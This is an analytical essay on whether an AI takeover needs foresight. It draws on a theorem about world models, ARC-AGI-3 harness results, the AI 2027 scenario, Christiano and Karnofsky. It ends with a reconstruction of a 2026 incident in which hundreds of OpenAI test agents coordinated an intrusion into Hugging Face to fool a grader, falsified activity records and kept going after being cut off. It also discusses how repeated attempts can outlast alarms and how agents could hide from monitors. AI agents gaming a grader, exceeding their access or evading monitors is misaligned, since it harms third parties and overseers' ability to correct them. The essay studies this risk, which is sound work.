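Medical statisticians call a similar problem competing risks. A patient cured of heart disease lives longer and so has more time to develop cancer. The cure raises the probability that she will eventually die of cancer, even though it has no direct effect on cancer.

The same holds for catastrophes. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic each have a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, independently of each other, and that either would end the story. The probability that at least one happens within 50 years is

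1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%.

The exponent is 100 because humanity has to survive two threats in each of 50 years. The threats are equally likely, so each accounts for half of the total, or about 9.1%. If the skeptic's premise removes the takeover entirely, the probability becomes

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The pandemic's share has risen from 9.1% to 9.5%, although its yearly chance hasn't changed. In about 91 of 1,000 copies of the world, the takeover would have come first. Without it, those worlds remain exposed to the pandemic for the rest of the 50 years, which strikes four or five of them.

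The correction hardly matters at such low rates, but it grows quickly when the threats are more likely. If each has a 2% chance per year, the total risk over 50 years is about 87%, and removing the takeover lowers it only to 64%. The pandemic's contribution to the total rises from 43% to 64%, because nearly half of the worlds that would otherwise have had a takeover have a pandemic instead.

How people react to the good news could matter more. In the example with 0.2%, suppose governments relax once they hear that a takeover is impossible, and the yearly chance of a pandemic doubles to 0.4%. The total over 50 years goes back to about 18%, which cancels the benefit. If they instead use the time and money they save to halve the yearly chance to 0.1%, the total falls to 4.9%.

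The calculation also assumes that the takeover stays impossible for all 50 years. If, after 20 years, AI systems with foresight replaced those without it, and the yearly chance of a takeover then returned to 0.2%, the total would be 14.8%.

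## The view that the premise is false or temporary

The two responses above accept the skeptic's premise, but a third rejects it or expects it to stop being true. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, whatever its designers intended. Others agree with the skeptics about language models but expect a different kind of AI to replace them. If agents already have foresight, the skeptic's argument doesn't rule out a sudden takeover, and if only a later design will have it, the argument holds until somebody builds that design.

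### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably reaches many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent was built or trained, so it could apply to a language model as well as a robot.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. In each state the agent can take one of several actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, such as the chance that a push opens a stiff door. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, which matches the predictive sense of the term that the skeptic's argument requires.

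The goal depth n, one of two numbers that describe the agent's competence, is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence. Delivering a parcel, then fetching a key, then unlocking a staircase has depth 3. Goals can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer, and it does well only if it picks the option more likely to work.

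The failure rate d measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time (80% × (1 − d)). It must meet that standard for every goal up to depth n.

Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then reconstruct each P with an error of at most

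√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

If a door opens on half of all pushes (P = 0.5) and an agent has d = 0.1, the bound at n = 6 is √(0.5 / 4.5), or about 0.33. The reconstructed estimate could then be anywhere from 17% to 83%, a range so wide that the estimate hardly counts as knowledge. At n = 51 the bound is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.11, and the estimate must lie between 39% and 61%.

The reconstruction is a little like inferring a friend's beliefs from the bets they take. Suppose a robot can aim for one of two outcomes, that a door opens at most 20 times in the next 50 pushes or that it opens more than 20 times. A competent robot aims for the likelier one. If someone gradually raises the threshold and the robot switches to the other outcome at about 35, it is acting as though the door opens 70% of the time. More pushes allow a more precise measurement, so the error shrinks as n grows. The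 formula is the usual standard error of a proportion measured over n − 1 trials, √(P(1 − P)/(n − 1)), multiplied by √(2/(1 − d)).

Even an agent that usually fails must know its world well if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. An agent with d = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth n = 451 the bound is again about 0.11.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

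They also prove that agents they call myopic, whose goals must come true immediately after the first action, can act perfectly without encoding any of the probabilities. The proof constructs such an agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer the probabilities from its choices. This fits the skeptic's picture of a learned habit, since an agent that only has to get the next response right can do without a model.

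The main theorem would still apply if, as a skeptic might say, language-model agents merely chain many such responses together, because the theorem depends on what the whole chain achieves. If the chain reliably reached deep goals, it would encode a world model even though each response looked like a reflex.

### How far the theorem answers the skeptic

The theorem supports one step of the skeptic's argument by giving a mathematical reason to think that broad competence over many steps requires prediction. Richens and colleagues add that an agent forced to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure means death, would have to meet their standard and so would need a model. LeCun could accept all of this. But if present agents are competent at long and varied tasks, the theorem casts doubt on his claim that they have no such model. Someone who thinks they lack that competence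 can treat their failures as a sign that the model is missing.

Even for capable agents, the assumptions leave out much of what makes a takeover difficult. The proof requires that every state can be reached from every other, so any mistake can be undone. But an agent that people have switched off can't return to its earlier state. The proof also requires that the probabilities stay the same over time. This assumption fails if a security team studies the last break-in and changes its routine, unless the description of each state includes everything the team has learned.

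The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that somewhat less general agents must contain a model too. This brings the theorem closer to real agents, which see only part of the world. It helps less with the skeptic's hardest case, where the difficulty comes from adaptive opponents and irreversible errors.

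The bound is also too loose for rare events. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of alerting a human supervisor. With n = 51 and d = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.021, twice that probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the alert as impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true probability would require an n of about 22,000. An agent loses little by ignoring a 1% risk in everyday work, but a plan with hundreds of such steps would probably fail.

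An agent can also predict well without knowing what causes what. Suppose that whenever the agent takes an action, an alarm sounds and a guard arrives in the same step. The agent can predict both without knowing whether the alarm brings the guard or the guard sets off the alarm. But without knowing this, it can't predict whether the guard will still come if someone cuts the alarm's wire. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

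Finally, encoding a model is different from using it to plan, and the paper makes no claim about use. A booklet that gives the best route between every pair of stations on a railway encodes a map, because a patient reader could reconstruct much of the network from it. But the booklet contains no method for finding a new route when a line closes. The skeptic's premise is about working out consequences, and a policy could in principle resemble the booklet. The comparison gets less convincing as the range of goals grows, because a booklet that covers every long journey soon becomes impossibly large, while a map and a search method stay small.

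### A test in unfamiliar games

The theorem doesn't establish whether present agents are competent in situations they haven't met before. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can also click on a cell. Without being told the rules or the goal, the player must explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what counts as winning and plan how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basic mechanics, which later levels combine.

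The designers tried to keep remembered answers from helping. They banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both at half the combined length of two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used it only if at least two of them finished it.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides a typical human's number of moves by the agent's and squares the result. An agent that takes 20 moves where a person takes 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 moves gets 1%. In official runs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, but the 2025 preview allowed up to 96,000 moves in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration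 for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9% for the new model. Much of that rise depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had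 got past the first. The Decoder reported that the official setup discarded Sol's reasoning after every action.

| Model and reasoning effort | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | Official setup at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Standard | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
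| GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Differences between harnesses matter as much to the skeptic's premise as differences between models. A player who works out the consequences of a move and then forgets them looks much like one who never worked them out. The very low scores of early 2026 were therefore weaker evidence that models lacked foresight than they seemed. An experiment in the foundation's own paper also supports this, though less clearly. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand. On another game,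 it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Part of the success on the first game evidently came from the people who built the harness.

Astra's efficiency is the best evidence here against the strong reading of the premise, that language-model agents cannot simulate at all. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial and error takes extra moves, so an agent that learns a game's rules and then reaches the goal more directly than most people is very probably working out where its moves will lead.

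A skeptic can still suspect that a model's success at these games comes from a very broad habit. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how companies might have beaten the two earlier ARC benchmarks by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles and training models on the solutions. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for these puzzles even though its instructions didn't mention one. A company could generate practice games in the same way. The foundation guards against this by keeping the test games private and making them unlike the public ones. That makes memorised solutions unlikely, but a model could still have learned a general skill at games of this kind.

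The games also do not test the skeptic's hardest case. A player can undo a move, retry after a failure by losing some points, and practise on an easy opening level before the difficult ones. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Determinism makes prediction far easier. Every P is then 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is zero, and so is the theorem's bound for any agent that meets the theorem's conditions. An attempt to seize power, by contrast, would depend on people whose reactions are uncertain.

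### Predictions in text and in code

If Astra does work out the consequences of its moves, it could do so inside the network, in the text it writes, or in programs it runs.

Zhu distinguishes two things text can teach about actions, besides which one to choose. One is a forward model, which predicts the result of an action and can be learned from sentences like "She pulled the lever and the bridge rose." The other is an inverse model, which infers the action from its result, as in "The bridge was up, so somebody had pulled the lever."

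Some researchers look for the resulting knowledge inside networks. They train a small program, called a probe, to read information such as the positions on a game board from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network's moves change as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues cite successful experiments of this kind, along with two later studies that report signs of planning in networks that nobody designed to plan. They also point out that representing the current board is not the same as predicting the next one, and that a probe may itself supply some of the knowledge it seems to find.

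Some evidence also counts against a hidden model. The language model that gave directions in Manhattan would have passed many tests of whether it had a map before researchers blocked some of the streets. Good results in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of what a network contains, and we learn more from experiments that change the conditions.

A model may also predict consequences in its written reasoning, by writing down what an action would lead to, reading that text and continuing from there. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first ARC benchmark in March 2026, seven years after its introduction, while models with such reasoning had made rapid progress. This suggests that working through a problem in text adds something that stored responses lack.

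The foundation also saw limits, writing in the spring of 2026 that reasoning models could automate a field only if their training covered enough knowledge of it and their answers could be checked exactly. Programming and mathematics, the fields for which LeCun already makes an exception, meet both conditions. Astra's later results weaken the first condition, since the games demand very little knowledge. They don't affect the second, because it is clear when a player has won.

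The scores complicate the case for written reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra got 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the standard harness. Keeping track of what has happened therefore seems to matter more than long deliberation before each move. Outsiders can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't easily tell where the predictions come from.

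Notes and programs are easier to inspect. On the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps it planned to take next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. The counterfactual simulation here is visible, and it runs on software that the agent wrote after encountering the game.

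*Schema* (2026) uses this method deliberately. Its agents try to work out how an unknown environment behaves by writing a program that reproduces its behavior, and the study tests them on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. The foundation warns that results on the public games aren't a valid measure of progress, because designers can prepare for them. The warning doesn't change the fact that a program can supply the predictions.

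ARC Prize itself says that such results belong to the model and its tools together. This matters when someone compares a model with a human who had no computer, but much less for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous agent could use tools too. LeCun's objection to the language model may be correct even if the complete agent can predict consequences.

External simulators have a limit that matters for takeover. An agent can write down the rules of a maze after watching it, but nobody has a set of rules for how a government would react to an attempted coup. The agent could ask a language model to play the government, but the answer would still depend on what the model had learned from text and whether that knowledge holds in an unprecedented situation. Neither the theorem nor the games refute this weak reading of the premise.

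### Byrnes's expectation of a successor

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, accepts much of the skeptics' case against language models, but he expects a different kind of AI to cause a catastrophe. He is among the most pessimistic people in the field. When an interviewer pressed him for a number early in 2026, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%, with many caveats.

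In his view, language models get most of their ability from imitation, because they output what they predict a person would write next. People also learn from results and plan with a model of the world. Someone who wants to lift a hot pot can realise that they need oven gloves without getting burned first.

Byrnes thinks the main weakness of language models is that they can't keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge, which is a little different from the skeptic's premise. Most of what a model knows is in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Whatever it discovers later has to fit into the text it can read at one time. Over thousands of years, people invented science and technology without being given the answers, and Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed simulated world would do the same. An agent might predict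 consequences very well in a game, where the knowledge it needs fits into a page of notes, and still fail this test, so Astra's scores don't refute him.

He has changed his wording but not his position, writing in June 2026 that he regretted having said that language models would plateau. He thinks they might keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter, just as chess programs keep improving but will never take over the world.

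The most common reply is that nobody plans to rely on imitation alone. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train their models on tasks whose results a program can check, and a large enough variety of such tasks might supply what imitation lacks. Byrnes answers that his definition of a language model already includes this training. He thinks it changes the model less than the amount of computation suggests, because the model learns only whether a long attempt succeeded or failed, whereas it gets a correction on every word of ordinary text. He cites research in which the trained model's answers usually appeared among a thousand attempts by the untrained one. Picking one attempt in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information. He isn't sure how well studies from outside the companies reflect their best methods.

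Other critics suggest that a company could train the next version of a model on the experience of a million copies of the current one. Byrnes expects errors to build up, because a model that learns from its own mistaken conclusions will make further mistakes. One critic replied that people and experiments could check the conclusions before the model learns from them. This reply is persuasive for software, where a test takes seconds, but less so for politics or military strategy, where checks are slow and ambiguous. A takeover would need skill in those fields.

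Byrnes would bet against language models ever taking over, but says he doesn't know exactly what a takeover requires. He is more confident about their successor, which he calls brain-like AGI. The human brain shows that a physical system can do what he thinks language models can't, and he believes researchers will eventually discover how it works or invent something equivalent. Such a system would choose actions by their results, and he expects it to pursue those results ruthlessly unless someone finds a way to make it care about people. The good behaviour of present models doesn't reassure him, because he thinks it comes largely from imitating people.

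### How long the postponement might last

If Byrnes is right, the risk of a sudden takeover moves to a later date, much as Barten moved part of his estimated risk to other kinds of AI. Byrnes's rough guess is 5 to 25 years from now, though he allows for less or more.

People who doubt language models can also doubt that human-level AI will arrive that soon. One critic of Byrnes argued that the success of language models is the only good reason to expect it soon, and that if they stall, it will have to wait for a discovery that neuroscientists have sought for decades. Another replied that computing power has changed the situation. That critic estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000, and may cost about $30,000 in five years. Cheap computation lets many more people try out ideas, although it doesn't guarantee that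 any of them will work.

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a rule of thumb in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If nothing else is known, the wait for the next breakthrough should be about as long as the time since the last one. The design behind language models dates from 2017, nine years ago. A common version of the rule puts the chance of an equally important breakthrough within t years at

t / (t + 9).

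This gives a 50% chance of a breakthrough within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the nine years become 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little more than five years.

The rule is useful against anyone who assumes that something needing a new paradigm must be a century away. But it measures the wait for any breakthrough of a certain size, while the skeptic's premise requires one that provides foresight. If only one in three large breakthroughs did so, the 25% chance would fall to about 8%. Alexander argues separately that the wait could be short, because companies have little reason to pursue other designs while larger language models keep getting better. Once that stops, they can apply their existing computing power to proposals researchers have already published.

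LeCun's company and others have begun some of that search. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls the present an "age of research again, just with big computers".

The value of a postponement also depends on how the successor arrives. Alexander expects progress to continue at roughly its present speed, so that people would see the danger approach. Byrnes expects little warning. He thinks that once the new design does anything impressive, superintelligence might take fewer than 30 person-years of further research, and that the design might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in no more than two years. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level system, in which case governments couldn't control it by monitoring large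 data centres.

That guess is especially open to doubt. One critic calculated that a network with as many connections as the brain, about 100 trillion, would need 100 terabytes of memory at one byte per connection, far more than any gaming card has. Byrnes could answer that an artificial system may not need a separate number for every connection in the brain. Neither side can settle this until someone builds the system. If Byrnes is right about the speed, most of the time to prepare would come before the new design looked dangerous.

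## Whether a sudden loss of control needs a plan made in advance

Of the five threats, sudden takeover seems to depend most on foresight. Carlsmith made planning part of his definition of a dangerous system. Under the skeptic's premise, a takeover could happen only if something other than the machine's foresight ordered the steps, chose the moment and made up for mistakes.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

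*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a takeover story in enough detail to check this step by step. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and presents the story as one of many possible futures. In one of its two endings, called "race", AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The endings diverge in the autumn of 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 wins over the committee, and later members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. In 2028 the armed forces deploy it widely, and it directs the building of factories that produce a million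 robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves them, and a single new system replaces both. A year later that system releases engineered pathogens, and drones kill the survivors.

The table sorts these steps by what each would demand of an AI. The sorting is not part of the original scenario.

| Step | What kind of step it is | Does the premise block it? |
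|---|---|---|
| Hiding its aims from the company | Can be tried on a small scale | No |
| Designing a loyal successor | The technique can be tried on a small scale, but the handover must work the first time | Largely |
| Winning over the committee and officials | Known skill | No |
| Persuading the armed forces to rely on it | Known skill | No |
| Building the robot economy | Can be tried on a small scale | No |
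| Merging with the Chinese AI under cover of a treaty | Must work the first time against opposition | Yes |
| Killing almost everyone | Must work the first time against opposition | Yes |

In this story, Agent-5 gains control largely through politics, and people have left a long written record of how to practice it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that their story would hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". Lobbyists can usually try another argument when one fails, so they don't have to plan every move in advance.

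What people want also determines most of the order of the steps, so people do much of the combining that the skeptic considers the hard part. OpenBrain wants a better system because it is in a race, and the generals want new weapons because they believe China is building them. Agent-5 doesn't have to plan to win over the committee before the army, because the army becomes interested after the earlier deployments have gone well.

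Agent-4 gets plenty of practice at hiding its aims because its training rewarded answers that looked honest, but it still gets caught. The company would have stopped using it if two committee members had voted the other way, so at this point the takeover depends more on human judgement than on the AI's foresight.

The loyal successor is harder to explain without foresight. An agent can test methods of shaping a new system's goals on small models, but it also needs some reason to want a loyal successor. *AI 2027* partly explains how such a motive could arise. Early in training, an agent might gather resources and influence because it has reasoned that they help with its task. Because this reasoning uses computing power, further training gradually removes it, and the agent goes on seeking influence for its own sake. That would be a learned habit in the skeptic's sense. But designing a new system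 around a secret purpose takes much more than a habit of seeking influence in everyday work, so the premise makes this step unlikely but not impossible.

In December 2027 Agent-5 could perhaps launch an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. An agent without foresight could not weigh that risk, but it might still hold back because nothing in its training had led it to attempt a coup.

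The merger and the killing are different. In the merger, each AI must predict how a system that doesn't exist yet will treat it, and nobody can rehearse a worldwide attack with pathogens. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the attack would succeed, even with superhuman planning. It argues that defenders would have equally advanced technology, since the scenario has people curing cancer and perhaps ageing by 2029. That objection is weaker if the AI already controls the institutions that would organise the defence, as it does in the scenario by 2030.

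Humans could still lose control even without the steps that the premise blocks. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, more than two years before the killing. But the remaining events look much more like gradual disempowerment than a sudden takeover, because officials hand over most of the power themselves and hardly anyone resists. Without a loyal successor guiding the process, the systems that people come to depend on might not have any particular goal.

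The scenario also gives OpenBrain a clear lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives it two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. An AI trying to seize power would then have to anticipate other AIs as well as people, so having to simulate the consequences of new plans would be an even greater obstacle.

### Many systems failing together

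A sudden loss of control might happen without an AI seizing power. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that the catastrophe will come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators. He describes a slow decline and, more relevant here, a sudden breakdown.

*What failure looks like* describes a sudden loss of control that starts when training and economic competition favour "greedy" patterns, which are ways of behaving that expand their own influence. Such a pattern can spread without foresight if developers keep the systems that show it, perhaps because those systems also impress their users. In this scenario, the systems gradually come to run much of society. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts some of them, their failures disrupt others, and people can't restore order.

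The shock determines when the failures happen, so no AI has to choose the moment. Systems that share a weakness can also fail at the same time without any agreement among them. For example, 100 automated systems might run power, payments and transport, each with a 1% chance of failing on a bad day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail together is less than one in ten million. But if all 100 run on the same model and the same flaw causes every failure, the chance that all of them fail together is 1%.

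The systems wouldn't need to foresee the human response either if people couldn't respond. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that large numbers of fast AI systems with deep expertise could make the world hard for humans to understand. Today someone who deploys an AI system usually has to understand the work it will do, but Christiano expects companies to automate this understanding too. Engineers who had relied on AI to explain a power grid might not be able to repair it after the AI failed.

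One part of Christiano's story does depend on foresight. His influence-seeking systems behave well while that brings them influence, and stop when they stand to gain more from the chaos. To make that switch deliberately, a system must compare what would happen if it kept behaving well with what would happen if it stopped. A system with only learned habits could still go wrong when conditions changed, but it would be as likely to stop working as to grab power.

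A breakdown is also not yet a takeover, because once the failures ended, people could start turning off and replacing the many machines that didn't work, even in a damaged economy. To keep control, the machines would have to resist this for years while people tried new ways of getting around them. Some might have learned a habit of resisting shutdown, but a fixed habit is a poor defence against people who change their methods. Under the premise, a sudden breakdown therefore remains possible, but lasting AI rule after it is much less likely. The breakdown could still be a catastrophe if it cut off vital supplies.

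### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower people through their numbers, without being cleverer than them. He thinks there would be a "civilization-level problem" if AIs with human-like skills set out to disempower humanity and there were about as many of them as there are people. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, describe the cause as an AI "population explosion". Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it as often as its computers allow.

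As Karnofsky states it, the argument fails under the premise because it relies on human-like skills, which include foresight. Even a very large army would struggle if its soldiers couldn't anticipate the enemy's next move. But numbers might partly make up for a lack of foresight by allowing more attempts. If each attempt to break into a system has a 0.1% chance of working and nobody notices the failures, 1,000 agents that each try once have a 63% chance of at least one success.

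The calculation changes if people notice. Suppose that each attempt also has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that leads people to shut down every agent. If the agents go one after another, the chance that a success comes before the first alarm is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%,

and adding more agents doesn't raise it. Numbers help most with problems on which an agent can fail in private, such as finding a flaw in software that it has copied to its own computer. They help much less with persuading a general to change sides.

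The copies would also have to act together. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that a few companies each running a million copies of their best models would amount to about ten minds, because the copies of a model share its values. Copies with the same habits may respond alike without communicating. That makes joint action easier, but it doesn't help them choose a good moment for it. They could all misjudge the human response in the same way, and once defenders have learned to stop one copy, they can probably stop the rest.

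### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together against an organisation without its consent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the event in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

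OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone. By mistake, between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a note asking for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours 53 agents had written more than 1,000 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

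Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

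Nobody designed the campaign at the start. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task as the first, but a much larger budget, took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it did not lead the attack, which began as a side project. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face on 11 July, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. Other coordinators emerged and divided up the work. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

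### Habit or foresight in the attack

If we accept the premise, habits and feedback can explain much of this. An agent tried something and reported it, and when it worked, others copied it. The agents may also have learned to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had exchanged messages during training since May, and the research model behind most of the attack was trained in that period. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that some of the training had taught agents to collaborate. On this reading, a large group can carry out a complicated operation over several days without any member ever having a plan for the whole.

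Other details are hard to explain without foresight. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, because the result would help the others. Some prepared signals that would send information back after they had stopped running. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the answers, because they expected the grader to penalize this. About 7% of the agents falsified small parts of their activity records to test a method that might later deceive the grader. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, also thought the intruder was working out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

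The agents' experiments fitted a grader that they had never seen and that didn't exist. They had formed an idea of it from a research paper and worked out how it would respond to actions they hadn't yet taken. This is counterfactual simulation with a false model of the world. It is strong evidence against the claim that language-model agents cannot simulate at all, even if running experiments is itself a habit that models pick up from scientific and technical writing.

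It fits rather well with the weaker claim, that their predictions fail in unfamiliar situations. The agents went to enormous trouble because of one mistaken prediction. They also seem to have given little thought to the people opposing them. After Hugging Face began shutting the agents out, one that lost access guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An AI trying to take over a country would need to understand its opponents better than that.

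Most of the records were too long for anyone to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. They warn that the model may have made the agents look more coordinated and more impressive than they were.

Even so, the attack casts doubt on the idea that one agent must know the whole plan for a takeover. Some 700 agents got into another company's systems, dividing the work among themselves as they went along. They could do this because most failed attempts set them back only slightly. Taking over a society would include steps where failure would be a more serious setback.

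### Whether clumsy attempts get stopped

The first AI agents able to threaten humanity may be bad at planning. Language-model agents are particularly weak at planning over weeks or months and at recovering when a plan goes wrong, so a system might become dangerous through its skill at hacking or persuasion well before it became a good strategist. Its early takeover attempts would then be clumsy and easy to see, and people could learn from the failures before a more capable system tried.

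The reassurance depends on what people do after they see an attempt, and the weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a poor precedent. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the same kind of activity, but they decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents had new message boards. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

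The case against a takeover without foresight depends on failure being final, but OpenAI's agents were discovered, lost their message board and got another chance within two days, and their next attempt went further. In the earlier example, an AI that tried repeatedly had only a 9% chance of success because the first alarm ended its attempts. If only one alarm in ten leads people to shut it down, that chance rises to 50%, given enough attempts. Many attempts can then make up for poor foresight, as long as no single failure does lasting harm to the AI's chances.

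People would presumably react more strongly to an open attempt to seize power than to cheating on a test. OpenAI has since announced tighter isolation, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. But if a company trains its next model on the cases it caught, it may remove the misbehaviour, or it may teach the model to misbehave in ways its monitors miss. An agent could acquire this habit of concealment without ever predicting what its monitors would do.

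Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the warnings may soon stop. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the attack with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or looked up its answers. Relative to that, the attack feels to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. In the takeover she has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work, and governments and armed forces come to depend on the result. In August 2026, she expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

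Her 50% is an impression, and she says that the agents were hardly trying to be sneaky or to "play the long game". She thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated grader. Someone who accepts the premise should disagree with her there. People would supply the computing power, the new models and the growing dependence, so the agents wouldn't have to plan for those. But they would have to stay hidden for months from investigators who change their methods after every discovery. The July attack is weak evidence that they could, because the agents worried about an imaginary grader and paid little attention to the people who could stop them.

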